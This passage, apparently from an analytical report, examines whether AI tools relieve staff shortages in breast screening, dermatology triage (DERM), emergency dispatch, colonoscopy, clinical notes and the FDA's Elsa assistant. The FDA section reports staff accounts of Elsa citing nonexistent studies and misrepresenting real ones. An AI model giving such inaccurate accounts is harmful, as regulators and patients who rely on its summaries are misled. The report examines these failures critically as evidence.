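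That is close to the difference PRAIM found. Statistical adjustment can help with differences that researchers recorded, but not with a radiologist's unrecorded hunch. However, if radiologists had used the AI mainly on suspicious scans, the AI group should also have had more recalls. It had slightly fewer, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Denmark's screening programme has also used AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent, and the reading workload fell by a third. This comparison was not randomised either, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

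Hernström and colleagues noted in February 2025 that some screening programmes were already introducing AI. The main safety result, on interval cancers, was published in January 2026. So even in the best-tested use of medical AI, some services started before this result was available, though they had earlier studies to rely on, including MASAI's interim analysis of about 80,000 women.

The British government announced its own trial, EDITH, in February 2025. It planned to enroll nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether one specialist using AI could do a job that now takes two. British women are normally screened every three years, so a full count of interval cancers cannot be ready before 2028. The longer gap also gives missed cancers more time to grow, so Britain has good reason not to rely on the Swedish result alone.

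### Will the saved readings relieve anyone?

A programme that saves 9,200 readings per 10,000 women could use the time to rest its staff or to screen about 8,000 more women with the same total number of readings. Recent guidelines recommend extending screening to younger and older women, so some programmes will probably screen more women.

Britain invites women aged 50 to 71 for screening every three years, or about seven times in a lifetime. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months to two years, or at least 17 times. If Britain adopted both the Swedish schedule and MASAI's method, patients might benefit, but radiologists would have about a third more readings to do than they have now.

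Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, estimates the effect of AI on radiology as a whole. His model divides American radiologists' work into tasks and estimates how much time each kind of AI will save on each task within five years. It assumes that the savings are independent, so the share of time left is their product:

**Time left = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …**

For mammograms, he assumes that AI will clear half of the scans without a radiologist, that automatic drafting will save 20 per cent of the time on the rest, and that a few other tools will save 1 or 2 per cent each. Together they would cut reading time by about 62 per cent. If a radiologist still had to look at every scan, as in MASAI, drafting and the other tools would save only about 23 per cent.

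Across all tasks, Langlotz projects a 33 per cent fall in hours, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent. He expects growth in scanning to more than offset this, because the number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, has nearly doubled in a decade. Doubling in ten years would mean growth of about 41 per cent in five, which is not quite enough to offset his central projection and would leave total hours about 5 per cent lower. However, he did not model growth explicitly, based many of his inputs on his own judgement, and describes the projected savings as the upper end of what is likely.

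The table applies the same savings to the College's figures, assuming that Britain starts with 68 per cent of the radiologists it needs and that their number grows by 3.9 per cent a year, the recent average. It shows demand growing either by 5.9 per cent a year, the five-year average for complex scans, or by 9 per cent, the latest figure.

| Hours saved by AI | Shortfall after five years, 5.9% growth | Shortfall after five years, 9% growth |
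|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 47% |
| 14% | 28% | 38% |
| 33% | 8% | 20% |
| 49% | None | None |

Langlotz's central estimate would therefore make a large difference to the British shortage, but his lowest would do little more than stop it growing, or less if demand keeps rising at the latest rate. (American practice differs from British, so this is only a rough guide.)

Experience so far is closer to the bottom of his range. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI, and 58 per cent use it to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it to help interpret images, 13 per cent told the College that it had reduced their workload, 15 per cent said it had increased it, and most saw no change. This is consistent with Langlotz's model, in which tools that only detect abnormalities or reorder the queue save almost no time. MASAI saved time because it changed how many people had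 to read each scan.

Few researchers have directly studied AI's effect on the radiologist shortage. Achour, Zapata and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 publications in *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* and found that only eight considered AI's role in the shortage itself. They judged that the evidence was not yet mature.

### Why air traffic control is harder to test

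Reading a mammogram ends in one decision, to recall the woman or not. A biopsy or a cancer registry usually shows later whether she had cancer, even if everyone who read the scan was wrong. By contrast, if a traffic manager accepts a reroute from SMART, nobody finds out what would have happened on the original route.

Screening trials can also randomise each woman separately, because how a radiologist reads one woman's scan has little effect on another woman's result. Rerouting one flight, by contrast, changes the traffic that other flights meet, so the FAA would have to randomise whole days or regions and would have far fewer cases to compare.

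The events that matter most in air traffic control are also much rarer. If a tool made no difference, a trial would need roughly 460 events to match MASAI's margin, and no country has that many mid-air collisions. A trial of a separation tool would have to count something more common, such as aircraft passing closer than the rules allow. Researchers could also replay recorded traffic to controllers in a simulator, where they know which aircraft would have come into conflict.

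SMART would be easier to test because its likely errors are common and mild. The FAA could show managers the tool's recommendations on randomly chosen days and only record them on the others. It could then compare total delays and how often a sector received more aircraft than its staff could handle. The FAA could still do this now that the tool is in national use.

Finally, the Swedish programme already had two radiologists read each scan. When AI replaced the second, a radiologist still read every scan, and the existing practice supplied the comparison group. A controller working a position alone has no second person for AI to replace. Keeping a comparison group also takes staff time. MASAI's standard group needed about 48,000 more readings than the AI group, and a service that is already short of staff has the strongest reason to go without a comparison group.

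## Results from AI deployed in clinics and emergency call centres

Few services test a tool as thoroughly as the Swedish screening programme did. Partly because dermatologists are scarce, England's National Health Service (NHS) lets hospitals use AI to discharge patients from the urgent skin-cancer pathway while the manufacturer is still collecting evidence on the tool. Staff shortages are a smaller or less certain reason for using AI in emergency calls, colonoscopy and clinical notes, but checking can also fail in other ways with these tools.

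### Skin cancer and the dermatologist shortage

Skin Analytics makes the English tool, DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy). NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, describes how it works in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). After a family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, staff photograph it through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. DERM assigns the lesion to one of seven categories, choosing the most serious if the lesion has features of several. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the case.

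DERM can work autonomously, in which case no clinician looks at the lesions it classifies as benign. A hospital can instead have a clinician check those lesions before it discharges the patient, which NICE calls a second read.

NICE cites a 2021 report that found 659 consultant dermatologists working in the English NHS and 159 full-time vacancies, so roughly one post in five was empty. At least ten NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had no consultant dermatologist. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that doctors referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. Only about 6 per cent of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so a tool that could safely rule out cancer would save specialists a lot of work.

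### Adoption before the proof is complete

NICE initially advised NHS hospitals to wait for more research before using DERM, in the August 2024 draft of *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024). In explaining the draft, NICE said that staff shortages were a cause of delays, but that some of the evidence on autonomous use raised concerns about missed or delayed cancer diagnoses.

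A separate panel reversed this advice after objections to the committee's process. It found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, and would have recommended DERM if it had. The committee had already accepted that DERM would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist, that it might halve the number of eligible lesions referred to a dermatologist on the urgent pathway, and that hospitals had ways to limit the risks. In May 2025 NICE therefore recommended DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence.

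NHS England calls this "use and learn". The argument for it is that waiting also harms patients, and that some questions, such as how a tool affects waiting lists, are hard to answer without using it. Under NICE's conditions, hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy and have a clinician review every lesion in people with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data. The company must confirm each year that it is collecting the evidence, and NICE can withdraw its recommendation if it doesn't.

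Hospitals are therefore using DERM before the evidence is complete, as the shortage account predicts. However, NICE has published the questions that remain open and set a date for answering them, which the FAA did not do when it extended SMART nationwide.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether DERM relieves the shortage. NICE writes that it is "unclear whether DERM could free up capacity". About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for it, for example because hair covers them. Some patients whom DERM discharges still have a skin condition that needs treatment, so they may join the routine queue. A good teledermatology service, in which dermatologists assess photographs without AI, might discharge about as many people.

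NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) treats DERM's effect on workload, compared with teledermatology alone, as essential evidence. The company is responsible for collecting and analysing the data, though NHS England has set up an independent group to oversee this. In March 2026, NICE decided that a comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology's was helpful but no longer essential to its final decision.

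### How accurate is DERM?

Much of the evidence on DERM comes from its manufacturer, Skin Analytics. In the company's data from NHS services, DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer was 97 per cent. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had the information needed to calculate this figure. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported results from two hospitals, and *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) compared DERM with teledermatology. Both papers have authors from the company. The most useful independent check is *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), which studied the first three months of DERM's use at a hospital trust in north-west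 England. None of its authors lists an affiliation with the company.

| Evidence | Sensitivity of DERM | Sensitivity of dermatologists | Company involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data, 2020–2023 | 97% | Not compared | Yes |
| Thomas and colleagues | 96–100% | Not compared | Yes |
| Marsden and colleagues | 94.0% | 97.0%, from photographs | Yes |
| Earnshaw and colleagues | 95.3% | 88.5%, in person | No |

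Marsden and colleagues' result is compatible with a true sensitivity from 84.7 to 98.1 per cent, and they did not test whether DERM and teledermatology were equivalent. NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. This is a weaker finding than MASAI's, which ruled out a difference larger than a margin set in advance.

The comparison in the bottom row is biased in DERM's favour because Earnshaw and colleagues calculated both figures from lesions that dermatologists had chosen to biopsy. The dermatologists had therefore been suspicious even of the cancers they did not name as the most likely diagnosis. DERM named the exact diagnosis in 28.6 per cent of biopsied cases, compared with 61.6 per cent for the dermatologists, who could see DERM's answer. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that DERM should report only whether a lesion looks malignant, premalignant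 or benign, so that a wrong diagnosis is less likely to mislead the doctor.

Thomas and colleagues reported no cancers among 1,783 patients whom a later version of DERM had marked for discharge, and argued that this justified dropping the second read for low-risk lesions. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, pointed out that DERM had not assessed 24.7 per cent of the cases, and that the paper did not give the number excluded for each reason. They also noted that recorded cancers fell from 15.9 to 8.0 per cent of cases at one hospital between the earlier and later phases, and from 15.5 to 9.7 per cent at the other. A change in the patients is unlikely to explain such large falls at both hospitals at once.

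Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients in the later phase were still waiting for a biopsy or its result and were therefore counted in the paper as cancer-free. If so, the pressure on the NHS made the tool look safer than it was. The original team's published *Response* accepted part of this criticism but said it did not substantially undermine the results. It added that DERM was still meeting its targets in about 30,000 lesions at 11 NHS deployments, a finding that again comes from the company's own monitoring.

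### Is the second read worth the time?

At the trust that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, a dermatologist reviewed every lesion DERM would have discharged. Of 311 such lesions, the reviewers discharged 231 and sent 80 for an in-person appointment. Four of the 80 were cancers. One was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do.

Four cancers in 311 is about 1.3 per cent. At that rate, Thomas and colleagues should have found about 23 cancers among their 1,783 patients, but they found none. The patients or DERM's settings may have differed, but missing biopsy results could also explain the gap.

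The review used 80 appointments to find four cancers, or one for every 20 appointments. About one urgent referral in 17 is cancer, so the patients whom reviewers called back were nearly as likely to have cancer as the average urgent referral, although four cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the NHS thinks the average urgent referral is worth a specialist's time, it should probably think the same of these patients.

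These numbers are small, but the second read could matter more nationally. NICE cites an estimate that it would raise sensitivity from about 95 to 98 per cent. Among 10,000 urgent referrals, including 600 cancers, DERM would miss 30 cancers alone and 12 with a second read. But the second readers are dermatologists, the scarce staff whose workload the tool is supposed to reduce. The trust discharged 274 of its 1,230 lesions before an in-person appointment, and a dermatologist had looked at all 274. DERM couldn't assess the images for 43 of those 274.

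NHS England recommends that hospitals begin with a second read and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence", but it doesn't say how many cases they should review first. Short-staffed hospitals have more reason than most to stop reviewing early. If DERM wrongly discharged 1.3 per cent of the lesions it called benign, a hospital that reviewed 100 of them would have a 27 per cent chance of finding no mistakes.

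The evidence plan suggests the company might watch for automation bias by tracking how often clinicians disagree with DERM. Like an acceptance rate, the disagreement rate is ambiguous without biopsy results or planted cases.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers had the opposite problem in an early randomised trial. They did not defer to the software enough.

When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher who recognises it can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to calls at Copenhagen's emergency medical service and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software showed dispatchers an alert on a random half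 of the calls it flagged as possible cardiac arrests, and recorded but hid the alert on the rest. The researchers then used Denmark's cardiac arrest register to find out which patients had had one.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

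None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, and a simple calculation gives a range from about two points worse to seven points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. But dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so most seem not to have acted on the visible alerts.

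Dispatchers had some reason not to act on every alert, since about 82 per cent were false. Across both groups, acting on every alert would have identified another 54 cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency calls, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That could be worthwhile in a city with ambulances to spare, because a cardiac arrest kills within minutes. If crews are scarce, some of those ambulances will be unavailable for other emergencies.

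The dispatchers could also check the alert against what the caller said, an independent source that many reviewers of AI lack. This let them reject false alarms, but they also failed to recognise 22 real cardiac arrests while an alert was on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have trained the dispatchers more. Lack of time is a less likely explanation, since the whole centre received only about five alerts a day.

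The trial report does not mention a staff shortage, and the software took over none of the dispatchers' work. The software was unavailable for about a quarter of calls because its servers were too small. If the centre had cut staff or training because it expected the software to be available for every call, those calls would have been more dangerous.

### AI on the non-emergency line

Later research has added little. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since January 2021. Only two were randomised trials, and together they showed no consistent improvement in dispatch. Eleven studies built a model from past records and tested it only on similar records, not on independent data.

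In the United States, some short-staffed emergency centres let AI answer their non-emergency lines to give call-takers more time for urgent calls. This comes closer to replacing staff than the Danish alert did, because the AI speaks to the caller and nobody else may be listening. None of the 18 studies in the review tested this use. The review covered only medical calls and excluded conference papers, so it could have missed a relevant evaluation. Figures from vendors or the centres themselves cannot replace an independent evaluation.

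The most dangerous error would be failing to recognise an emergency when someone calls a non-emergency line. Suppose a line receives 300 calls a day, three of them are real emergencies, and the AI fails to transfer 5 per cent of those three. It would miss about one emergency a week, but a vendor could truthfully report that it handled 99.95 per cent of all calls without such a failure. To judge the tool, a centre would have to listen to a sample of recordings and find out what happened to the callers. It should also count the callers who hung up while waiting for a person before the AI was introduced, since an overloaded line can miss emergencies too.

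### Colonoscopy without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. AI can help by highlighting possible growths on the screen, but a specialist still has to perform the whole examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at several Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist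 reports that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

The best-known measurement of deskilling from medical AI comes from an observational study, so something else may have changed when AI was introduced. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The study's comparison included the 648 later colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors doing many more examinations may hurry and miss more, even if they have lost no skill.

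The two explanations call for different remedies in a short-staffed hospital. If AI weakened the doctors' skill, they need regular practice without it, but if workload caused the fall, that practice would not help and could add to their work. Both explanations could also be true, since busy doctors might come to depend on the AI more quickly.

The growths that doctors stopped finding also seem to have been mostly the less dangerous ones. According to The Hospitalist, doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas per patient with any adenoma before AI and 0.28 after. Multiplying by the share of patients with an adenoma gives the number per hundred colonoscopies:

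**Before: 28.4 × 0.22 ≈ 6.2. After: 22.4 × 0.28 ≈ 6.3.**

So detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed, according to a rough calculation from rounded averages. This makes an immediate rise in missed cancers look less likely than the headline figure suggests, though small adenomas matter too, because some grow. Doctors found six cancers in the 795 colonoscopies before AI and eight in the 648 after, too few to show a trend.

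Published replies include a letter by Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, which draws on earlier research into automation bias. A letter cannot separate the effects of skill from those of workload. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, keep their caseloads equal, and then test both groups without AI.

Even if the whole fall is due to deskilling, a clinic may still gain from the AI if it uses the tool often enough. Suppose that doctors with AI find adenomas in 34 per cent of patients (an invented figure) and that their unaided rate has fallen from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If the clinic uses AI for a fraction x of patients, it finds more adenomas than before when

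**34x + 22.4(1 − x) > 28.4, so x > 52%**

A clinic that uses the AI tool for every patient is better off until the tool breaks down, but a clinic that can afford to use it for only a third of its patients would have done better without it.

### Clinical notes

AI can also listen to a consultation and draft the notes, which the doctor then corrects and signs. The argument for using it in understaffed clinics is that less paperwork leaves doctors more time for patients. The doctor is well placed to check the draft because she was in the room. However, her memory of the consultation stays fresh for only a few hours, and she may see 20 patients in a day.

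Hua (2026) argues in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* that when AI makes text easy to produce, the bottleneck moves from writing to verifying. This theoretical preprint is about office work in general, so it is weak evidence about clinics, but its argument is a reason why drafting time alone is a poor measure of how much AI reduces staff workload.

Suppose a doctor writes 20 notes a day at six minutes each, which takes two hours. If she checks an AI draft straight after each appointment, each check takes two minutes, and she saves 80 minutes a day. If she leaves the drafts until the evening, when she remembers less, each takes four minutes. She then saves only 40 minutes and does 80 minutes of work after hours. A study that counted only the time she spent on notes during clinic hours would measure this second case as a saving of two hours.

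If doctors checked drafts less, they would save more time but leave more errors in the signed notes. If 3 per cent of drafts contain an important error, such as a missing allergy or the wrong dose, and a doctor with 20 patients a day catches two-thirds of them, she signs a seriously wrong note every five days on average. Counting her corrections doesn't show how many errors she missed, so someone has to compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations. Notes that doctors wrote themselves need the same check, because they contain mistakes too.

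### How soon does an error show?

A service can adopt a tool early with less risk if it finds out about the tool's errors quickly.

| Use | Typical error | When it is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac-arrest alerts | The software or dispatcher misses an arrest | Within minutes for the patient; once someone matches the call to the register for the service |
| Clinical notes | The signed note omits an allergy | When another clinician relies on the note, or never |
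| Skin lesions | The tool discharges a patient with cancer | When the lesion changes and the patient returns, perhaps months or years later |
| Colonoscopy | The doctor misses an adenoma | At the next colonoscopy, or years later as cancer |

Early signs of harm are useful to a service only if someone connects them to the AI tool. Copenhagen could make that connection because Denmark registers cardiac arrests whether or not the dispatcher recognised them. An American centre with AI on its non-emergency line might learn of a death the same day without knowing that the caller had first spoken to the AI.

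Conditional adoption works less well when errors take a long time to appear. DERM's three-year trial period should be long enough to reveal many missed melanomas, but fewer of those missed in its final year, and a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma may go unnoticed for longer. A missed cancer is also found only after the discharged patient comes back and waits for an appointment and a biopsy. The staff shortage that justified early use lengthens these waits, which delays evidence against that use. NICE could reduce the problem by asking hospitals to re-examine a random sample of discharged patients after a few months. If 1.3 per cent of discharged patients had cancer, a sample of 1,000 would reveal about 13 cases.

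Waiting for cancers to appear after colonoscopies would take far too long, so hospitals have to measure doctors' performance directly. The Polish centres could detect the fall in performance because doctors still did some examinations without AI and someone counted the adenomas they found. A hospital that always used AI would have no such record, so it would not find out how well its doctors worked without AI until the system went down.

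## What operators and officials report about AI and staff shortages

If a service has no record of how its staff perform without AI, the only evidence may come from the people who buy and use the tools. Only they can say directly why an institution wanted a tool, and a senior official in Washington has stated the reason plainly. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, have described trying to check a tool after the agency lost a fifth of its workforce.

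### A stated intention to make up for lost staff

In August 2025 Gregory Barbaccia, then the US government's chief information officer, said the Trump administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for the loss of federal employees, more than 148,000 of whom had left since January. He called AI "the number one thing that is going to help people mitigate the staffing shortages" (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says*, 2025).

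Barbaccia's statement is the most direct evidence that institutions adopt tools to relieve their staff, the second link in the shortage account. But Barbaccia was describing the whole government, not any particular tool, and the administration had caused much of the shortage through layoffs and resignation offers. A wish for a smaller government could explain both the cuts and the promotion of AI.

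Barbaccia wanted AI to gather the information a person needs and present it clearly, and the person to make the decision. This could leave the person without an independent source of information. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked in the Biden administration, told Nextgov/FCW that firing experts and trying to replace their experience with AI "doesn't work".

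Federal CIO Greg Barbaccia left at the end of August 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026). In an interview summarised in FedScoop's *Federal CIO Greg Barbaccia on AI-ready federal talent*, he counted more than 3,600 federal uses of AI in the previous year and expected the number to double. This count shows that AI use is spreading, but it doesn't measure whether AI is doing the work of employees who left.

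### Elsa, the FDA's assistant

The FDA's workforce doubled between 2008 and 2024 to the equivalent of 19,744 full-time employees. The agency still struggled to recruit and keep investigators, which reduced the number of inspections, according to *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. By January 2026 the agency had lost more than 4,400 people, or about 21 per cent of its September 2024 workforce, MedTech Dive reports.

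In May 2025, after a pilot with scientific reviewers, the FDA set a deadline of 30 June for introducing AI in all its centres. On 2 June it launched Elsa, an assistant that uses a large language model to read, write and summarise. The FDA said it was already using Elsa to speed up scientific evaluations and reviews of clinical trial plans, and to choose which sites to inspect. The commissioner, Marty Makary, called the launch "ahead of schedule and under budget". The FDA gave no error rate for Elsa in its announcement.

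The timing is consistent with the FDA adopting AI because it was short of staff, but the agency did not give that reason. Pharmaphorum's *Amid staff cuts, FDA looks to AI to 'optimise' reviews* notes that Makary didn't mention staffing when he introduced Elsa. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, said that staff in several parts of the FDA had tried AI tools before the launch and found that the tools could speed up reviews, though a fully staffed FDA might have wanted faster reviews too.

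Makary said that one reviewer now did in six minutes what used to take two to three days. Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug centre, made a similar claim in Regulatory Focus' *FDA plans to roll out AI agency-wide for reviews*. Neither said whether the time included checking the output. As an invented example, suppose a task that used to take 20 hours now takes Elsa six minutes, plus eight hours for a reviewer to check the answer against the source documents. Elsa still saves nearly 60 per cent of the time, but a reviewer who skips the check finishes about 80 times faster than one who doesn't, and an overworked manager may not ask how she finished so quickly.

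Staff disagreed about how reliable Elsa was. One reviewer quoted in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported uploading test reports, asking Elsa about them and finding only "two minor mistakes" when checking the answers. Two senior officials said Elsa gave outdated answers, such as naming a former commissioner as the current one.

In July, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one of CNN's sources as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Futurism reports that another complained that the "heightened vigilance" Elsa required wasted time. NBC Palm Springs (2025), relaying CNN's report, adds that Elsa could not open many of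 the documents reviewers needed to judge a product's safety.

Walsh had offered an explanation in June that could reconcile these accounts. He said in Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025) that Elsa could not invent things when it worked from a document library and had to cite it, but could when people used it without a library. The satisfied reviewer had worked from uploaded documents. A reviewer can use a citation to find the source, but the summary may still misrepresent the document or omit its most important finding.

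Three employees are a tiny sample of the roughly 6,000 who used Elsa each week, by Walsh's count. Their reports show that errors occurred and took time to find, but not how common the errors were or whether any affected a decision about a drug.

Makary told CNN that he had not heard these specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that he accepted it could "potentially hallucinate", like other language models. An FDA spokesman said CNN had mischaracterised the information the agency gave it. Makary also said that most staff used Elsa to organise work, such as finding studies and summarising meetings. Finding studies was not an especially safe use, though, if Elsa was inventing references. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* contrasts Makary's account of how staff used Elsa with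 his earlier claims that it would revolutionise approvals.

Walsh's main reassurance was that FDA staff are "really brilliant people" who notice when something is wrong, and that several of them review each piece of work before it leaves the agency. The staff cuts weakened both protections. PharmaVoice reported that many managers with decades of experience left through an early retirement programme, and a reviewer at the device centre told MedTech Dive that several divisions no longer had team leads.

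### How the FDA uses Elsa now

The FDA (2026) launched version 4.0 of its AI assistant, Elsa, on 6 May. Staff can now use it to search the web, generate documents and build custom agents (versions of Elsa set up for particular jobs). The agency has also merged more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO and begun connecting it to Elsa, so that staff no longer have to upload documents for each conversation.

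This should address the complaint that Elsa couldn't access the right documents. But if Elsa selects the documents, reviewers may not notice that it has missed a test report, whereas they know which reports they upload themselves.

The FDA says that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs. If 6,000 people each used ten outputs a week and a proper check took ten minutes, checking everything would take 10,000 hours a week, the work of 250 full-time staff. That is an hour and 40 minutes per user each week, which is feasible if Elsa saves them more time than that. It becomes less feasible as staff use Elsa for longer documents and more of their work.

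According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, FDA officials told the 2026 meeting that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for reviews. If Elsa halved that time, each review would take a quarter less work, enough to make up for losing 21 per cent of the reviewers. But reviewers who gather information themselves also come across evidence that the summary might have left out, so some of the time saved may come from work that lets them check the summary.

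The officials also reported 98 per cent accuracy when AI helps to redact confidential material from public records. If that means 2 per cent of confidential passages stay visible, and the errors are independent, a release with 50 confidential passages has a 64 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If most of the errors are unnecessary redactions, the risk is much lower.

Makary and Walsh have since left. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Kyle Diamantas, as acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. She also cites the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group, which counted a 148 per cent rise in the FDA's reported uses of AI between 2024 and 2025. Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy specialist, told her it was unclear who was now in charge of AI across the agency.

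### Why a short-staffed regulator matters twice

A hospital that fails to check its AI tool puts its own patients at risk. An understaffed regulator may fail to check the AI tool it uses, and it has fewer people to assess the tools that hospitals want to buy. Hospitals then rely on the regulator's approval and may do less testing because of it.

Suppose a regulator assesses 100 AI devices a year, ten of which have a dangerous flaw. With a full staff it finds eight of the ten, and two go on sale. If it is short-staffed and finds only six, four go on sale. If its AI assistant also omits the crucial evidence from a summary of one of those six, and nobody notices, five go on sale. If 50 hospitals buy each device, the three extra flawed devices lead to 150 more installations.

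Some evidence suggests that the shortage has affected how the FDA's device centre assesses AI. Jason Brooke, a lawyer for device companies, told MedTech Dive that the agency gave a client feedback on how to analyse an AI product's performance, then changed its expectations a year later. Other lawyers said that letters about problems with applications had become less detailed, and that new reviewers who took over midway were more cautious than their predecessors. Greater caution might delay a good device, but it isn't the failure in the example above. The lawyers' clients also want quick, predictable approvals, not necessarily thorough ones.

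The FDA has largely kept up its pace of reviews. Its device centre authorised 124 new devices in 2025, about as many as in 2024, and said it would meet its targets for review times. An Endpoints News analysis of the 53 new drugs and biologics approved in 2025 found that the agency met nearly all its deadlines, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026).

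If a team loses 21 per cent of its people and completes the same number of reviews, each remaining person completes 27 per cent more on average. They may be working longer hours, saving time with Elsa or checking applications less carefully, and the deadline figures don't show which. The device centre hasn't published its own staff losses. A former office director there said the cuts fell hardest on management and communications, so they may have affected reviews less.

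Hiring will not fix the shortage quickly. New device reviewers take two to three years to train, and GAO gives the same figure for food and drug inspectors. Frank Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote in July that the FDA had hired only 350 of a planned 3,200 reviewers and investigators. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that more than 1,000 posts were still open in November.

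The FAA also has to judge its own tool, SMART, because it both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation safety.

### Is fatigue the greater danger?

FDA staff describe exhaustion at least as vividly as they describe Elsa's mistakes. "People are all going to burn out at some point," the device reviewer told MedTech Dive. Steven Grossman, a consultant who follows the agency, said that even dedicated people "reluctantly start making compromises." A tool that removed tedious work might prevent more errors than it caused, though neither of them was comparing fatigue with AI.

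Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, cite a review of many studies in which burnout among doctors was associated with twice as many patient safety incidents. They also cite a survey of the heads of American academic radiology departments, in which the two main reasons for planning to use AI were reducing burnout and improving quality and efficiency. So some hospital managers, like Barbaccia, say they want AI to relieve their staff.

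Radiologists are less sure that AI will reduce their workload. In a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, 50.8 per cent expected AI to reduce their reporting workload and 49.2 per cent expected an increase, a difference of about 11 people. Most British departments that already use AI to interpret images told the Royal College of Radiologists that their workload had not changed.

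Two Chinese surveys reached opposite conclusions about AI and burnout. In a national survey of 6,726 radiologists, 40.9 per cent of those who used AI were burnt out, compared with 38.6 per cent of those who didn't. The association was stronger among people with heavy workloads. The researchers reported that the difference was highly significant, but a simple calculation from the sample sizes, which ignores the weighting they used, gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3-point difference. The other survey, which covered radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals, found that radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burnt out.

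Both results could be correct even if AI had no effect on burnout. If overworked departments are the first to buy AI, its users will be more burnt out than other radiologists from the start. If burnt-out radiologists then leave, those who have used AI for many years will be the ones who were coping. Both surveys questioned people only once, so neither can separate these explanations from a real effect. Following the same radiologists from before a tool arrives until a year or two afterwards would help to do so.

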